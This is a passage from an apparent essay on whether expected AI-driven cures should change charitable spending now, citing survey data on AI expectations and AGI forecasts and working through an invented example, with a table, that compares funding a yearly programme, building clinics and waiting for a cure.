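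None of these experiments concerned AI. In a comparable test, researchers could tell randomly chosen donors that AI may soon cure malaria, tell others about an unrelated advance in AI, and then give everyone money to keep or donate for mosquito nets. The results might differ from those for geoengineering, because the prospect of a malaria cure would not frighten people into doing more. Officials and large donors would also be worth testing, because a few of them control much of the money and some already hear arguments that aligned AI makes work on other causes unnecessary.

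### What people expect of AI

In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48 per cent ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. Job loss was the most common fear, held by 64 per cent.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a later survey that asked about forecasts rather than hopes, reports that 39 per cent of American adults and 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It also reports that, in Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers imply economic growth of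 5.4 per cent in 2030, while the median employee's imply 17.1 per cent. The staff know the technology well, but they also chose to work for a company whose success depends on it.

An outside panel expects a more demanding milestone much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of this happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people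 with excellent forecasting records, was 2047.

These dates may well be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

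The nuclear forecasts of the 1970s were wrong in the other direction, but the error was in how many reactors utilities would build, not in whether reactors would work. Todd's comparison is therefore good evidence that AI's capability will not disappoint in the same way, but little evidence of how soon people will benefit.

Even a Nobel-winning discovery can take a long time to help people. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier shared the 2020 chemistry prize for turning CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, which they had described in 2012. Regulators approved the first treatment made with it, for sickle cell disease and a related disorder, in late 2023. The American list price is $2.2 million per patient, and most people with sickle cell disease live in Africa. Someone who correctly predicted the discovery could still have been wrong about which patients it would have helped by now.

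Businesses have to make changes themselves before they benefit from AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Anthropic's models, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, fewer than their predicted dates for AGI might suggest. Among the public, 42 per cent expected a positive effect.

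### Working now or waiting for a cure

An invented example shows when expecting a cure is a good reason to wait. A disease kills people in a poor region, and a charity can fund a programme that saves 200 lives a year for $1 million, or $5,000 per life. Once a cure reaches the region, nobody needs the programme.

The charity could instead spend $10 million on new clinics. They would take two years to open and then save 200 lives a year until the cure arrived, with other donors paying the running costs. If the charity relied on the cure for this disease, it could spend the $10 million on other work that also saves a life for every $5,000, or 2,000 lives in total.

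| Years until the invention | Further delay before access | Lives saved by the yearly programme | Lives saved by the clinics | Better use of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 1,000 | 600 | Other work |
| 10 | None | 2,000 | 1,600 | Other work |
| 25 | None | 5,000 | 4,600 | Clinics |
| 5 | 10 years | 3,000 | 2,600 | Clinics |
| 10 | 10 years | 4,000 | 3,600 | Clinics |
| 25 | 10 years | 7,000 | 6,600 | Clinics |

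The date of the cure doesn't affect whether the yearly programme is worth funding this year. Saving a life costs $5,000 whether the cure is five years away or 25, and the charity can stop paying when the cure arrives. If the charity cancelled the programme after five years because it expected a cure by then, but access took another ten years, 2,000 people would die whom the programme would have saved.

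The date does matter for the clinics, because the charity pays for them in advance. They are the better choice if the cure will take more than 12 years to reach patients. A donor who considers only when the cure is invented would reject them in the five-year and ten-year cases. That would be a mistake in both cases if the cure took another ten years to reach patients.

Uncertainty about when the cure will arrive can also favour building the clinics. If access is immediate and the three dates are equally likely, the clinics save an average of 2,267 lives, compared with 2,000 from other work. A donor who planned only for the middle date of ten years would not build them. The possibility of a late cure raises the average because the clinics would then save many more people.

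Waiting can also be better if the same money will save more lives later. Suppose nobody else will pay for the cure, and delivering it costs $1,000 per life saved. A charity that holds back $1 million now gives up 200 lives but could save 1,000 later, so waiting saves more lives on average if the charity has more than a 20 per cent chance of being able to spend the money that way. Donors who waited to buy HIV drugs until the price collapsed in 2001 could treat far more patients with the same money. But the price fell because a company and many campaigners worked to lower it, and it might not have fallen if they had waited too.

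Waiting is riskier when the damage accumulates. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if AI provides a cheap way to remove it in 25 years, people will also have to remove the emissions from those 25 years. In the example, by contrast, a death this year does not make next year's deaths harder to prevent.
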